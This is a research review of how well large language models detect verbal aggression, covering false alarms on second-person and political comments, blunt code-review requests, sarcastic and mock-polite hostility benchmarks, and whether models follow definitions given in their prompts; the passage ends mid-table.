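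In a better test, Wang and colleagues put different introductions before the same 5,000 harmless comments. The neutral one was "In a discussion about something, someone commented:", and the political one replaced "something" with "politics" and "someone" with "a politician". With the political introduction, false alarms rose from 30 to 43 for GPT-4 Turbo, from 49 to 94 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 278 to 308 for Llama. For all three models, naming a Republican in the introduction raised false alarms more than naming a Democrat.

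These effects are less than 1.2 percentage points, compared with about 5 points when Yue and Vance added "you" to comments. The relative increases are similar, at 43% for GPT-4 Turbo's false alarms and 49% for Haiku's flags on deep replies. Wang and colleagues used a strict threshold at which the models rarely flagged anything, so a site with a lower threshold might see a larger difference in percentage points.

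### Is it "you" or the disagreement?

The evidence that LLMs mistake disagreement for aggression is much weaker than the evidence about direct address.

The edits show that "you" itself causes flags, but they close only part of the gap between comments with and without it. Haiku flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words 39 points more often than those with none, and rewriting such comments lowered its flag rate by only 12 points. Disagreement could explain the other 27 points, since people who say "you" four times in a comment on a news site are often arguing with someone. But such comments may also be longer or contain more questions, and some contain real insults that the crowd tolerated. A model might also interpret "they" in an edited reply as the person being answered.

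The results with the earlier comment shown are consistent with a bias against disagreement. When both comments addressed someone, Haiku's false-positive rate rose from 36% at the first level of replies to 50% at the fifth and beyond. After Yue and Vance rewrote the pronouns in both comments, it still rose from 30% to 41%. A long exchange between two people on a news site is usually an argument, so Haiku may have been reacting to the disagreement. It may also have been reacting to sarcasm, or to hostility in the earlier comment.

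In one of the printed pairs, however, Haiku flagged "I disagree with you all the time because you're wrong all the time" but passed the version with "them" and "they're". The disagreement is equally strong in both versions, so in this case it wasn't enough to trigger a flag without "you".

To separate the two causes, researchers would need to test pairs of sentences that keep "you" and change only the opinion, such as "I agree with you about the rent" and "I disagree with you about the rent". Neither Yue and Vance nor Wang and colleagues ran that test. Until someone does, a developer whose classifier flags "I disagree with you" can't assume that the word "disagree" triggered it.

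## Blunt requests and criticism in code review

In code review, a programmer checks a colleague's code change before it is merged. The reviewer's job is to find faults, and many comments are short orders such as "Rename this" or "Add a test". These comments are therefore a good test of whether a classifier can tell criticism of someone's work from an attack on the person.

In recent tests on programmers' discussions, LLMs usually recognized acceptable messages as acceptable but missed many that human raters called toxic. This is almost the reverse of the results for the news comments. However, none of these tests measured errors on blunt requests separately, and no published test seems to have done so.

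### What earlier studies counted as hostile

*Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review* (Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2020) studied "pushback" at Google, where every change needs a review. The paper defines pushback as "the perception of unnecessary interpersonal conflict" while a reviewer is holding up a change, so pushback depends on how someone feels, not on particular wording. In the survey, 606 programmers rated a review of their own code. When the researchers weighted the answers to represent ordinary reviews, 2% of code authors reported interpersonal conflict and 3% reported frustration. Far more developers (57%) had some kind of bad experience at least once a quarter, but many of these were probably just long delays.

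In *The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon*, Ferreira, Cheng and Adams (2021) read 1,545 emails from the mailing list where programmers discuss changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They looked for incivility, or "features of discussion that convey an unnecessarily disrespectful tone" towards the forum, its participants or its topics. Code can be a topic, so an attack on code can be uncivil. They found 112 uncivil emails, about 7%. All the emails were about rejected changes, so the rate for the whole list may well be lower. The researchers classified abrupt orders, such as "Do not use attachments to fix this problem", as "commanding", a category they consider negative but not uncivil.

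Sarker, Turzo and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Identification of Toxic Code Reviews Using ToxiCR*, trained a classifier on 19,651 review comments from four open-source projects. *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions* (2020) had found that earlier classifiers often misread technical terms, as well as words like "stupid" when programmers were being humble. The ToxiCR team's definition of toxicity covers insults, threats and personal attacks, but also swearing, flirting and sexual references. According to Zhuo, Yang and Peng (2025), in *Combating Toxic Language*, the raters were also told to count insults to a person's work. The raters labelled about 19% of the comments toxic, far more than in ordinary code review. *The Landscape of Toxicity* (2025) reports that ToxiCR flagged only 0.74% of 101.5 million comments on proposed changes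 on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

### One request in four wordings

In the examples below, a reviewer wants a programmer to rename a variable, the name for a stored value. The wordings are invented, and their labels are based on a reading of the two definitions.

| Wording | Ferreira and colleagues | Sarker and colleagues | Attack on a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Could you perhaps rename this?" | Considerate | Not toxic | No |
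| "Rename this." | Commanding, but not uncivil | Not toxic | No |
| "Rename this. The name is idiotic." | Probably uncivil | Probably toxic: insult to the work | No |
| "Rename this. Did you even read the guide?" | Probably uncivil | Open: no explicit insult | Yes |

"Rename this" is much less polite than "Could you perhaps rename this?", but both are only about the variable. "The name is idiotic" is rude about the programmer's work, and the programmer may well feel insulted, but the target is still the name. "Did you even read the guide?" targets the programmer, because "even" implies that they were too careless to do the minimum. Without that word, it could be a genuine question to a newcomer. A more polite request can still include a dig at the programmer, as in "Could you perhaps rename this? I assume you haven't got round to the guide yet."

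A classifier trained on the ToxiCR labels could easily flag the comment about the idiotic name and pass the question about the guide, when a detector of verbal aggression should do the opposite. A classifier could also flag the question for its form rather than its hostility. Qiu, Vasilescu and colleagues, in *Detecting Interpersonal Conflict in Issues and Code Review*, list direct questions and sentences that begin with "you" as signs of impoliteness. "You could rename this" begins with "you" but attacks nobody, and an LLM might flag it too, given the bias against "you" in the news comments.

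### What language models flagged and missed

In *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub*, Mishra and Chatterjee (2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether each of 1,597 comments contained "any toxicity", without defining toxicity. The comments came from GitHub issues, the threads where people report bugs and request features. The model caught 94% of the toxic comments (recall), but it also flagged 100 of the 1,495 acceptable ones, so 49% of the comments it flagged were toxic (precision).

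One false alarm was a reply to someone who had chosen an unstable version of a program. It ended "You have nobody to blame but yourself." This is blunt criticism of a decision, but it also blames a person, so either label is defensible. Mishra and Chatterjee concluded that 46 of the model's apparent errors were mistakes in the human labels. If all 46 were false alarms, correcting them would raise precision to about 72%. But they looked for labelling mistakes only where the model disagreed with the raters, so the corrections could only improve its score.

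Zhuo and colleagues tested newer models on the ToxiCR comments. They prompted each model to answer "Yes" if any part of a comment contained "rude, offensive, or disrespectful language". The table compares the models' results with ToxiCR's.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Acceptable comments flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.40 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.59 | 0.54 | 9% |
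| ToxiCR | 0.91 | 0.87 | 2% |

GPT-4.1 seems to miss four toxic comments in five, but some of these misses aren't attacks. Zhuo and colleagues quote three comments that every model missed: "yeah that sucked, fixed. Done.", "function keyword is a bashism and IMHO looks ugly" and "confused the hell out of me". (A bashism is code that works only in the command-line program Bash.) The raters counted mild swearing and insults to code as toxic, so these are misses under their definition, but a detector of verbal aggression shouldn't flag any of them. Nobody has counted how many of the other misses are like this, so we don't know what share of attacks on people the models catch. Zhuo and colleagues don't describe the false alarms either.

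Adding examples to the prompt didn't reliably help. With three toxic and three acceptable comments as examples, Gemini's recall rose to 0.55, but the share of acceptable comments it flagged rose from 4% to 28%. The true change may be smaller, because the paper's significance test implies that accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points, not the 16 reported elsewhere.

The most direct evidence on whether models can tell hostility toward people from hostility toward code comes from Anindya, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews*. They built ToxiShield, a browser extension that detects toxic review comments, explains what is wrong with them and suggests rewordings. For the explanations, they tested three LLMs on sorting 1,200 comments into 11 kinds of toxicity, including toxicity directed at an object. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had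 an average F1 of only 0.42. The models often labelled object-directed toxicity as another kind, such as profanity or insult, or as non-toxic. Newer models may well do better, but people also find the categories hard. When two of the researchers checked 100 cases, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.66.

The small model that writes ToxiShield's rewordings wrongly treated a comment as toxic when it politely suggested renaming a variable to "is_disgusting_for". Anindya and colleagues blame the word "disgusting" in the proposed name.

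### A prompt that separates people from code

In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) tested Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, on 898 GitHub conversations that people had already labelled. It flagged none of the 696 acceptable conversations as toxic, but caught only 101 of the 202 toxic ones. The model wasn't flagging every argument about code, but the result doesn't show how many of the acceptable conversations contained blunt requests.

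For a much larger study, the researchers gave a smaller model, Ministral, a detailed definition covering rude, dismissive, mocking or hostile language that could make a reasonable contributor feel unwelcome. The definition distinguishes hostility towards people from strong criticism of code. Under it, harsh technical criticism can be acceptable if it stays professional.

Ministral labelled 124,757 conversations, 805 of them as toxic. A second program picked out 1,874 conversations that Ministral had probably mislabelled. Two of the researchers split the job of checking these, and people also checked a sample of 5,000 from the rest. The corrections raised the number labelled toxic to 946, or 0.76% of all the conversations.

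The corrections and the errors in the sample imply that Ministral's precision was about 95% and its recall about 75%. Recall could be anywhere from about 65% to 81% because the sample contained only four missed conversations. The reviewers also saw Ministral's answer and explanation for the 1,874 selected conversations, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

A precision of 95% is very high when fewer than one conversation in a hundred is toxic. Of the seven false alarms in the sample, three involved comments in which someone's suggestion was discarded, and two involved a user who was impatient about an unfixed bug. These are the study's closest examples of errors on blunt but acceptable comments, and there are too few to estimate a rate.

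Rahman and colleagues also ran ToxiShield's detector, a small trained model, on the same 5,000 conversations. In its developers' own test, it had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.96. On these conversations, the published scores imply that it flagged about 14% of the acceptable ones and caught only about a third of the toxic ones. It often flagged isolated frustration or negative wording. The comparison with Ministral is unfair to ToxiShield, because its developers trained it on single comments and the sample excluded the conversations that Ministral was most likely to get wrong. But the result shows that high scores on one collection of programmers' comments may not carry over to another.

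ToxiCR's scores carried over much better to GitHub. It flagged 2.2% of the acceptable comments in its own dataset. At that rate, only about 23% of its flags on GitHub would have been correct, but two raters who checked 600 of the flagged comments called 89% toxic. Its false-positive rate on GitHub must have been about 0.08%. Swearing, which counts as toxic here, is easy to detect, and most ordinary review comments are probably easy to recognize as acceptable. If the same is true of everyday chat, the earlier precision estimates based on the YouTube comments may be much too low.

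### Whose directness counts as normal?

The same wording can seem normal to one person and rude to another. At a Linux conference, Ferreira and colleagues asked a group of open-source contributors to judge an email that two automated tools had rated negative. Half called it civil, 30% called it uncivil and the rest weren't sure. The recipient, who was in the room, explained that the sender was a non-native English speaker and a co-worker of 20 years, which made the email harmless to them. Neither fact was available to the tools. This is only one email, and the tools measured sentiment, not aggression.

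Norms also differ between countries. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), 86 Japanese and 89 American employees wrote emails to a boss in their own language. Without AI help, the Japanese participants used significantly more indirect or softening language, such as apologies and polite forms of request. A classifier could therefore mistake a cultural difference for hostility, but the study doesn't show how often this happens because it didn't test how recipients or classifiers judge the emails.

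Someone writing in a second language may use "Rename this" because they don't know how to soften it, and an autistic programmer may use it because they prefer to be literal and direct. None of the code-review tests reports error rates by first language or by whether the writer is autistic, so it's unclear whether these groups receive more false alarms. A definition based on who or what a message attacks should be fairer to them than one based on politeness, because "Rename this" is blunt but doesn't attack anyone.

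### Harm without an insult

Some people would object that constant bluntness is harmful even if no message contains an insult. Egelman and colleagues quote a developer who left the Linux kernel project and wished it had more maintainers (the people who decide which changes to accept) "so that they wouldn't have to be terse or blunt". A respondent quoted in *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) says that dry comments can seem negative even though reviewers usually don't mean them that way.

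Developers at Google volunteered 210 reviews that had gone badly, and the tone of the feedback came up in 43 of them. Several were also frustrated when reviewers requested substantial changes without giving a reason. Someone who gets "Rename this" forty times a week could start to feel that their colleagues think little of them, even though no single comment is insulting.

The evidence for harm is stronger when feedback is harsh as well as blunt. Sarker and colleagues describe a survey of 93 developers in which women were less motivated to continue after destructive criticism. Participants considered how they would react to a set of review comments, according to HASEL, the research group whose members ran the survey. But destructive criticism can include sarcasm, threats or blaming poor work on a person's flaws, so the harm could come from those rather than from bluntness.

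*The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review* (Murphy-Hill and Cheng, 2022) found that the amount of pushback people receive at Google depends on their gender, race or ethnicity, and age. Murphy-Hill and Cheng estimate that it takes up more than 1,000 extra engineer hours a day at the company. The estimate doesn't measure the harm from blunt wording alone, because pushback also includes things like persistent nitpicking.

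The objection is plausible, but it doesn't justify defining "Rename this" as verbal aggression, because that would accuse reviewers over individual comments when the problem, if there is one, is the pattern across comments. Egelman and colleagues looked for such patterns without reading any text. They measured the time reviewers spent on a change, the time authors spent on it, and the number of rounds of comments. When all three were unusually high, 22% of authors reported interpersonal conflict, compared with almost none when all three were normal. Most of the flagged reviews still involved no reported conflict, so a company could reasonably use these measures to offer help, but not to decide who has been aggressive.

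## Hostility in polite or sarcastic wording: the CEI benchmark

A blunt request like "Rename this" sounds harsher than it is, while other messages are worded politely but meant as attacks on the recipient. A classifier can't recognise this kind of hostility from the words alone, because the same words would be acceptable from someone who meant them.

Language models that are a year or two old miss a lot of veiled hostility. The newest models do much better on a recent test, but its scenes come from a famous television drama that they may have partly memorized. No published test seems to measure how often models that catch veiled hostility also flag sincere politeness or friendly teasing.

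### How readers find the hostility

Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026), in *CEI*, give an example of sarcasm from a group of programmers. One of them has accidentally pushed an update that undid most of the day's progress. A teammate sighs and tells the group, "Well, that went... great." To understand this, a reader has to make several inferences:

1. Literally, the sentence praises how the update went.
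2. The teammate knows that the update undid most of a day's work, so the praise can't be sincere.
3. People often say the opposite of what they mean to show disappointment or to mock someone, so the teammate probably means that the update went badly.
4. The remark could mock the programmer or simply lament the lost work. The sigh makes the second reading more likely, as does the fact that the teammate worked on the project too.

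All three people who labelled this scenario thought the teammate felt sad, so recognising sarcasm isn't enough to identify an attack. If the teammate regularly mocked this programmer, the fourth step could easily lead to the opposite conclusion, much as the backstories in PersonaConflicts changed how people judged a speaker.

In the paper's passive-aggressive example, two siblings usually share the cooking and chores, but lately one has been cancelling plans and expecting the other to cover the evenings. Right before dinner, that sibling announces a night out with friends. The other replies, "Oh, it's fine, go ahead and go; I can make dinner again," and adds, "don't worry about me."

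The speaker literally gives permission and offers to cook. But by saying "again", the speaker points out that this has happened before, and by saying "don't worry about me", responds to a worry the sibling never expressed. The speaker also has a good reason to be annoyed, so the permission is probably a reproach. It might still be sincere, and the three labelers each chose a different emotion: sadness, surprise and joy.

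Even if the reply is a reproach, it is debatable whether it attacks the sibling's character or only complains about the chores. A classifier given only the message also lacks the best evidence, which is who has cooked recently.

### How Chun and colleagues built the benchmark

CEI stands for Contextual Emotional Inference. The benchmark consists of 300 scenarios in English, 60 for each of five kinds of indirect speech.

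| Kind | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm or irony | Says the opposite of what they mean, often to mock | "Oh sure, because that went well last time." |
| Mixed signals | Says something that conflicts with the situation | "I'm fine" (said with tears) |
| Strategic politeness | Hides criticism behind courtesy | "That's certainly one approach." |
| Passive aggression | Shows hostility through apparent compliance or withdrawal | "No, no, I'll do it myself. Again." |
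| Deflection | Changes the subject to avoid an uncomfortable topic | "Anyway, how about that weather?" |

Each scenario has two to four sentences of context, the roles of the speaker and listener, and one ambiguous remark. The settings are work, family, friendships and customer service. In 217 scenarios the two people are equals, and in the other 83 one has power over the other, as a boss or a parent does. Chun and colleagues started with 600 scenarios based on templates and kept half after a manual review. They didn't use real conversations, which would often be messier and give less background.

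Fifteen students at Kenyon College in Ohio labelled the scenarios, and the same three students labelled all 60 scenarios of a given kind. Each student chose one of eight emotions (joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger or anticipation) as the one the speaker most likely felt. If at least two students agreed, their choice became the reference label. If all three chose different emotions, another trained annotator decided.

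The three students each chose a different emotion in 94 scenarios and all chose the same one in only 43. These counts imply that two students labeling the same scenario chose the same emotion about 32% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labelers, was highest for sarcasm, at 0.25, and close to zero for deflection.

### The models' scores

Chun and colleagues asked seven models to name the speaker's emotion. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the reference label. The last row shows kappa for the students.

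| | Sarcasm | Passive aggression | Strategic politeness | Mixed signals | Deflection | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.3 | 18.3 | 28.3 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.0 | 18.3 | 28.3 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 22.0 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 18.3 | 18.3 | 25.0 | 21.7 | 23.3 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.3 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 15.0 | 23.3 | 20.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.7 | 20.0 | 21.7 | 28.3 | 15.0 | 19.3 |
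| GPT-5-mini | 11.7 | 15.0 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 18.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.3 | 8.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| Kappa between students | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

These scores are very low. About 23% of the reference labels are "surprise", so a program that always answered "surprise" would have scored higher than every model except Llama. The models did worst on sarcasm and passive aggression, the two kinds on which the students agreed most. Asking the models to reason step by step hardly changed their average score, and giving them three worked examples lowered it slightly.

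But the table makes some models look worse than they were. Chun and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their software couldn't read it, which happened with 37% of Gemini's answers and 28% of GPT-5-mini's. Of the readable answers, Gemini got about 21% right and GPT-5-mini about 26%, which is similar to Llama, whose answers were all readable.

The gap between models and people is also smaller than Chun and colleagues suggest. They compare the best model's 25% with a human figure of 54%, but that figure is the share of scenarios in which exactly two of the three students agreed, not a score on the task. The 32% agreement between pairs of students is a better comparison, although a new student would probably score somewhat higher, because an emotion that two people have already chosen is easier to match.

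### What the scores mean for a classifier

CEI's scores are weak evidence of whether these models would detect verbal aggression, because a model can understand a remark and still name the wrong emotion. An answer of "anger" for the teammate who said "great" would count as wrong, just as "joy" would, even though only "joy" suggests that the model took the praise literally. Models answered "sarcasm" ten times, although it isn't one of the eight emotions. Chun and colleagues converted these answers to "disgust", the reference label for only 4% of scenarios, so most of them probably counted as errors.

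A model can also name the right emotion and miss the hostility. The reference label for the sibling's reply is sadness, but someone can be sad about cooking again without reproaching anyone. Many of the scenarios also contain no attack. In one, a colleague asks Jamie about data missing from some slides, and Jamie responds by offering everyone donuts.

CEI has no labels for which remarks are aggressive, so nobody can use it to calculate recall or a false-positive rate. A developer who wanted to use the scenarios for this would have to relabel them for aggression.

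The new labels might be more consistent than the old ones. The students also rated how pleasant or unpleasant the speaker's feelings were, and they agreed more on these ratings, especially for passive aggression. In 34 of the 94 scenarios where they chose three different emotions, all three were negative. People may find it easier to agree that a remark is unfriendly than to agree on whether the speaker is angry, sad or disgusted.

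### Veiled attacks in online comments

An older dataset, *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (Kumar, Nandi and colleagues, 2021), does have a label for veiled attacks. It contains about 15,000 social media comments in Meitei, Bangla, Hindi and Indian English, each labelled overtly aggressive, covertly aggressive or non-aggressive. A covertly aggressive comment attacks someone indirectly, often through sarcasm or insincere politeness. In one example, a commenter implies that someone is a freeloader by asking when they will finish their PhD and how many more years they will take a scholarship "out of our tax".

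Covert aggression can be hard to distinguish from sincerity, even in the guidelines' own examples. The guidelines give "The country needs you" as an example of a non-aggressive comment, but it would be covertly aggressive if the writer were being sarcastic.

About 24% of the training comments are covertly aggressive, from 15% in Bangla to 47% in Meitei. Agreement between labelers was low at first, with a Krippendorff's alpha for aggression between 0.28 and 0.42, and improved after they discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines. Kumar and colleagues trained a simple classifier using short strings of words and characters. It classified 56% of the Hindi and English comments correctly but only 40% of the Bangla ones, lower than the 48% it would have reached by labelling every Bangla comment overtly aggressive. They don't report separate results for covert aggression, so the number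 of covertly aggressive comments the classifier missed is unknown.

*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) gives more direct evidence on missed hostility. Its test set has just under 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages, and three people labelled each one after reading the comments before it. They judged whether the comment might be toxic and whether its only problem was rude words. If they found a toxic implication, they described it and marked who it was about. For example, when one commenter asked why Ukrainians "think it's okay" to join a protest in Poland, the labellers took this to imply that the refugees were behaving badly.

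Schouten and colleagues examined 47 English comments in which all the labelers had found a toxic implication, so these should have been relatively clear cases. GPT-4o's interpretation matched or nearly matched one of the labelers' for 23 comments and differed for 10. It found no toxic implication in the other 14, or 30%. With so few comments, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 44%.

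It could also be higher than that, because the researchers used GPT-4o to select threads for the dataset and dropped the roughly 90% that it classified as harmless. If GPT-4o missed all the hostility in a thread, people never labeled that thread. However, many of the implications concern political parties or whole nations, so the 30% isn't a miss rate for attacks on a person.

Sarcasm was hard for these labelers too. Even among comments they all agreed had a toxic implication, kappa for whether the implication was sarcastic averaged only 0.19 across the six languages. Many of their other disagreements were harmless because they had described different implications of the same comment. The low agreement in CEI may partly have the same cause, since a speaker can be both sad and angry.

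Similarly, *ImpScore* (2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B detected less hate speech as the wording became more implicit. *Latent Hatred* (2021) examined 100 hateful tweets that a small trained model had missed, and in 19 of them the hatred came from how the parts of the sentence were connected. In "I like him and he's white", neither half is hateful, but together they can suggest that being white is a reason to like someone.

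There is less evidence about condescension. *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos, 2026) presents two detectors, the better of which had an F1 of only 0.528. The paper studies language that pities or belittles vulnerable groups, often without the speaker noticing. Condescension aimed at one person, such as "I'm sure this was the best you could do", is a different kind, and a detector for one may not work on the other.

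### How newer models handle mock politeness

The models tested in CEI and ToxiREX are out of date. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, October 2026) tests models including GPT-6 Astra on mock politeness, using scenes from *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese television drama about rivalry at the imperial court. In one scene, a consort congratulates a pregnant rival with the words "Sister Fucha is truly blessed, with child in just a handful of days." Everyone present knows that the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the remark hints that the child may not be his. The Empress understands this, but another consort takes the remark as praise.

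In one task, which is close to what a classifier has to do, the model reads the scene and decides whether a remark is sincerely polite, mock polite or openly rude.

| Model | Correct on this task |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 89.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 59.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% |

This is a large improvement, even though the task has only 106 questions. The best models were weaker at explaining the situation. GPT-6 Astra chose the speaker's true intention from four options 73% of the time and scored 58% on describing how each listener would react.

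Some of the success may come from prior exposure to the series. When Kang and colleagues changed the characters' names in 508 questions but kept the dialogue and relationships, the accuracy of another strong model, Qwen3.8-Max, fell from 68% to 58%. They don't report this test for GPT-6 Astra. The models also received the whole scene and a short description of every character, far more context than a workplace chat tool would normally have about two colleagues. The reference labels mostly follow one commentator's reading of the drama, although a podcast or the original novel supports that reading for about two thirds of the questions.

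### Does looking for hidden hostility cause false alarms?

A developer might respond to these misses by telling the model to look for hidden hostility, but the model may then flag sincerely polite messages too. If the instruction only makes the model more willing to flag messages, it acts like a lower threshold. A better instruction would help the model distinguish sincere politeness from hostile politeness.

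Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026), in *The Mask of Civility*, come closest to testing this. They gave six models 100 Chinese dialogues and asked whether each was polite, impolite or mock polite. One version of the prompt also included definitions and explained that mock politeness involves a mismatch within the words or between the words and the situation. With this version, accuracy rose for three models, fell for two and stayed the same for one. The largest gain was seven dialogues and the largest loss was three, so Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that such knowledge "significantly improves" recognition is too strong.

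The error breakdown covers only one model, Kimi K2. With basic instructions, Kimi confused mock politeness with politeness in about 8 to 10 of the 100 dialogues, mostly by taking the mockery as sincere. The definitions made this confusion less common and raised Kimi's overall accuracy from 82% to 85%, so for Kimi they removed more errors than they caused. This is mildly encouraging, but the net gain is only three dialogues.

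The reference labels may also treat some friendly teasing as impoliteness. In one dialogue labelled as mock polite, an interviewer asks an actor who hopes to make a film whether playing an ugly character would be okay. The actor laughs and says "sure". Most people would probably call this a joke that both of them enjoyed. If a benchmark counts it as impoliteness, a model can improve its score by flagging teasing, and the accuracy figures won't show the problem.

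Kang and colleagues added a textbook definition of mock politeness to the prompts of three models, and accuracy fell by 4.6 points for Gemma-4-31B, 11.5 for a small Qwen model and 15.8 for a version of that model trained on the drama. They don't report whether the models became too suspicious. Most of the questions were about intentions and listeners. According to the definition, listeners usually understand the attack, which could easily mislead a model when the question is about someone who missed it.

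There is some evidence that training can make a model exaggerate the conflict between a speaker's words and feelings. Kang and colleagues' trained models had to judge whether the two matched, partly conflicted or were opposite. The models chose "opposite" too often, and one did so for 42 of the 71 remarks where the conflict was only partial. The paper doesn't report how often they made the same mistake with sincere remarks, which would be more serious.

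Two studies of related problems used prompts that focus the model on how people behave, with different results. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) tested a prompt that makes GPT-4o first list how people in a conversation behave, including any mismatch between words and actions, and then look for manipulation. Compared with a plain prompt, it raised precision from 0.20 to 0.31 but lowered recall from 0.31 to 0.20, so the model became more cautious about identifying manipulation. The published F1 scores don't match these figures, so the result needs checking.

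*Illusion of Alignment* (2026) looked for hidden disagreement in conversations. Nine models did better when they worked through multiple-choice questions based on what people had said and done than when they just listed the disagreements. Recall rose for every model, by 11 points on average. F1 rose too, so any loss of precision didn't cancel out the gain in recall. A similar approach might help with hostility. A developer could ask the model what "again" refers to in the sibling's reply and whether anyone had expressed the worry that the speaker dismisses, instead of asking whether the reply is secretly aggressive.

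Even a good method would probably have low precision in an office, where sincerely polite messages far outnumber veiled attacks. Its flags would also be hard to check, because nobody can judge "That's certainly one approach" without knowing what happened before it.

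## Whether the model applies the definition it is given

A model given a definition of verbal aggression in its prompt may instead label messages by the notion of "toxic" or "aggressive" it learned in training, although developers usually assume that it applies their definition. For most messages this makes no difference. "You are stupid" is an attack under almost any definition, and "See you at three" is acceptable under all of them.

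Ordinary accuracy can't show whether a model applies the definition it is given. Suppose the definition covers only attacks on people, while the model's own notion of aggression also includes rudeness about someone's work. If the two agree on 95 messages in 100, a model that ignored the definition would still be 95% accurate. Its errors would appear only in the other five messages, such as "This is the dumbest proposal I have ever read."

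A model's accuracy can rise while its answers still depend on things other than the rules it is given. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four small open models label what one political actor did to another in news reports. Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised the average F1 across categories from 0.457 to 0.633. But in a smaller test, 21.2% of the answers changed when He and colleagues reversed the order of the codebook entries and kept every definition the same.

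Models respond to definitions, and recent ones sometimes respond to a single clause. But a definition corrects only some of a model's errors, and it has much less influence when it contradicts the usual meaning of the label.

### The model's own notion of "toxic"

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested whether models label better when their own notion is close to the definition. They used nine LLMs from 2023 to early 2025, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and six datasets of online messages. Each dataset has its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive content. They measured closeness in three steps:

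1. They asked each model to explain the concept, for example with "In your own words, what makes content toxic?"
2. An embedding program, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, converted both the model's explanation and the dataset's definition.
3. They calculated how similar the two lists were, and averaged the result over six embedding programs.

They then compared closeness with the model's accuracy when the prompt named the concept but didn't define it. The correlation across the 54 pairs of model and dataset was 0.74, but much of that arose because some datasets are easier than others. It fell to 0.41 after they controlled for differences between datasets.

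A correlation of 0.41 means closeness accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 0.62, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because each model supplies six of the 54 pairs. Part of the correlation may also arise because generally better models both explain toxicity more like an expert and label messages more accurately. The calculation controls for the dataset but not for the model.

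Casanova and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation, that models do better on texts they remember from training. They gave each model the first 40% of each text and measured how well it reproduced the rest. Models that reproduced the texts better were no more accurate once the dataset was taken into account.

As a quick first check, a developer can ask the model to explain verbal aggression. If the explanation lists swearing or a raised voice as signs of aggression, the model may flag messages that attack nobody. This check can't replace a test on real messages, because a model can explain the term well and still label messages badly.

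### Errors that survive a better prompt

Adding the dataset's own definition to the prompt raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Casanova and colleagues also tried adding four labelled examples, with and without the definition, and using software to choose the examples. None of these did better than the definition alone.

They report that prompting corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors. This figure is hard to interpret because it pools many prompts. At least half of them contained a definition deliberately taken from another dataset, and there is little reason to expect a wrong definition to correct many errors.

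However, the correct definition doesn't seem to have done any better. It changed 11.3% of the labels. There were only two possible labels, so each change either fixed an error or broke a correct answer:

fixed + broken = 11.3 per 100 messages

fixed − broken = 82.0 − 80.3 = 1.7 per 100 messages

With the correct definition, the models fixed about a third of their initial errors, or about 6.5 of the 19.7 wrong labels per 100 messages. They also changed about 4.8 labels per 100 messages from right to wrong, which was about 6% of their correct answers, so accuracy hardly moved.

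The models also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Prompting corrected 51.8% of errors made with a confidence between 60 and 70, but only 20.8% of those made with a confidence above 90. In a separate test, six of the models got three more chances to answer, first with labelled examples, then with the definition, and finally with a request to reconsider. This corrected 18.7% of all errors and 8.5% of those made with the most confidence. The models could see their previous answers, which may have encouraged them to repeat those answers.

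Some of the models were probably using their own notion of toxicity, but some of the persistent errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. If a crowdworker labelled an obvious insult as acceptable, a model that applies the definition perfectly will keep contradicting that label with high confidence, and its answer will be counted as an error. Casanova and colleagues repeated the test on a dataset designed to reduce one known bias in the labels, and prompting corrected at most 38.2% of any model's errors there. That makes this bias an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out ordinary labelling mistakes.

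### Confidence under a wrong definition

The wrong definitions were also useful for testing whether a model gives any sign that its instructions don't fit the task. The table shows the results for three of the six.

| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Labels changed | Shift in share flagged | Average confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The dataset's own | 82.0% | 11.3% | reference | 88.1% |
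| Hate speech on Twitter | 78.5% | 23.1% | −12.1 points | 88.1% |
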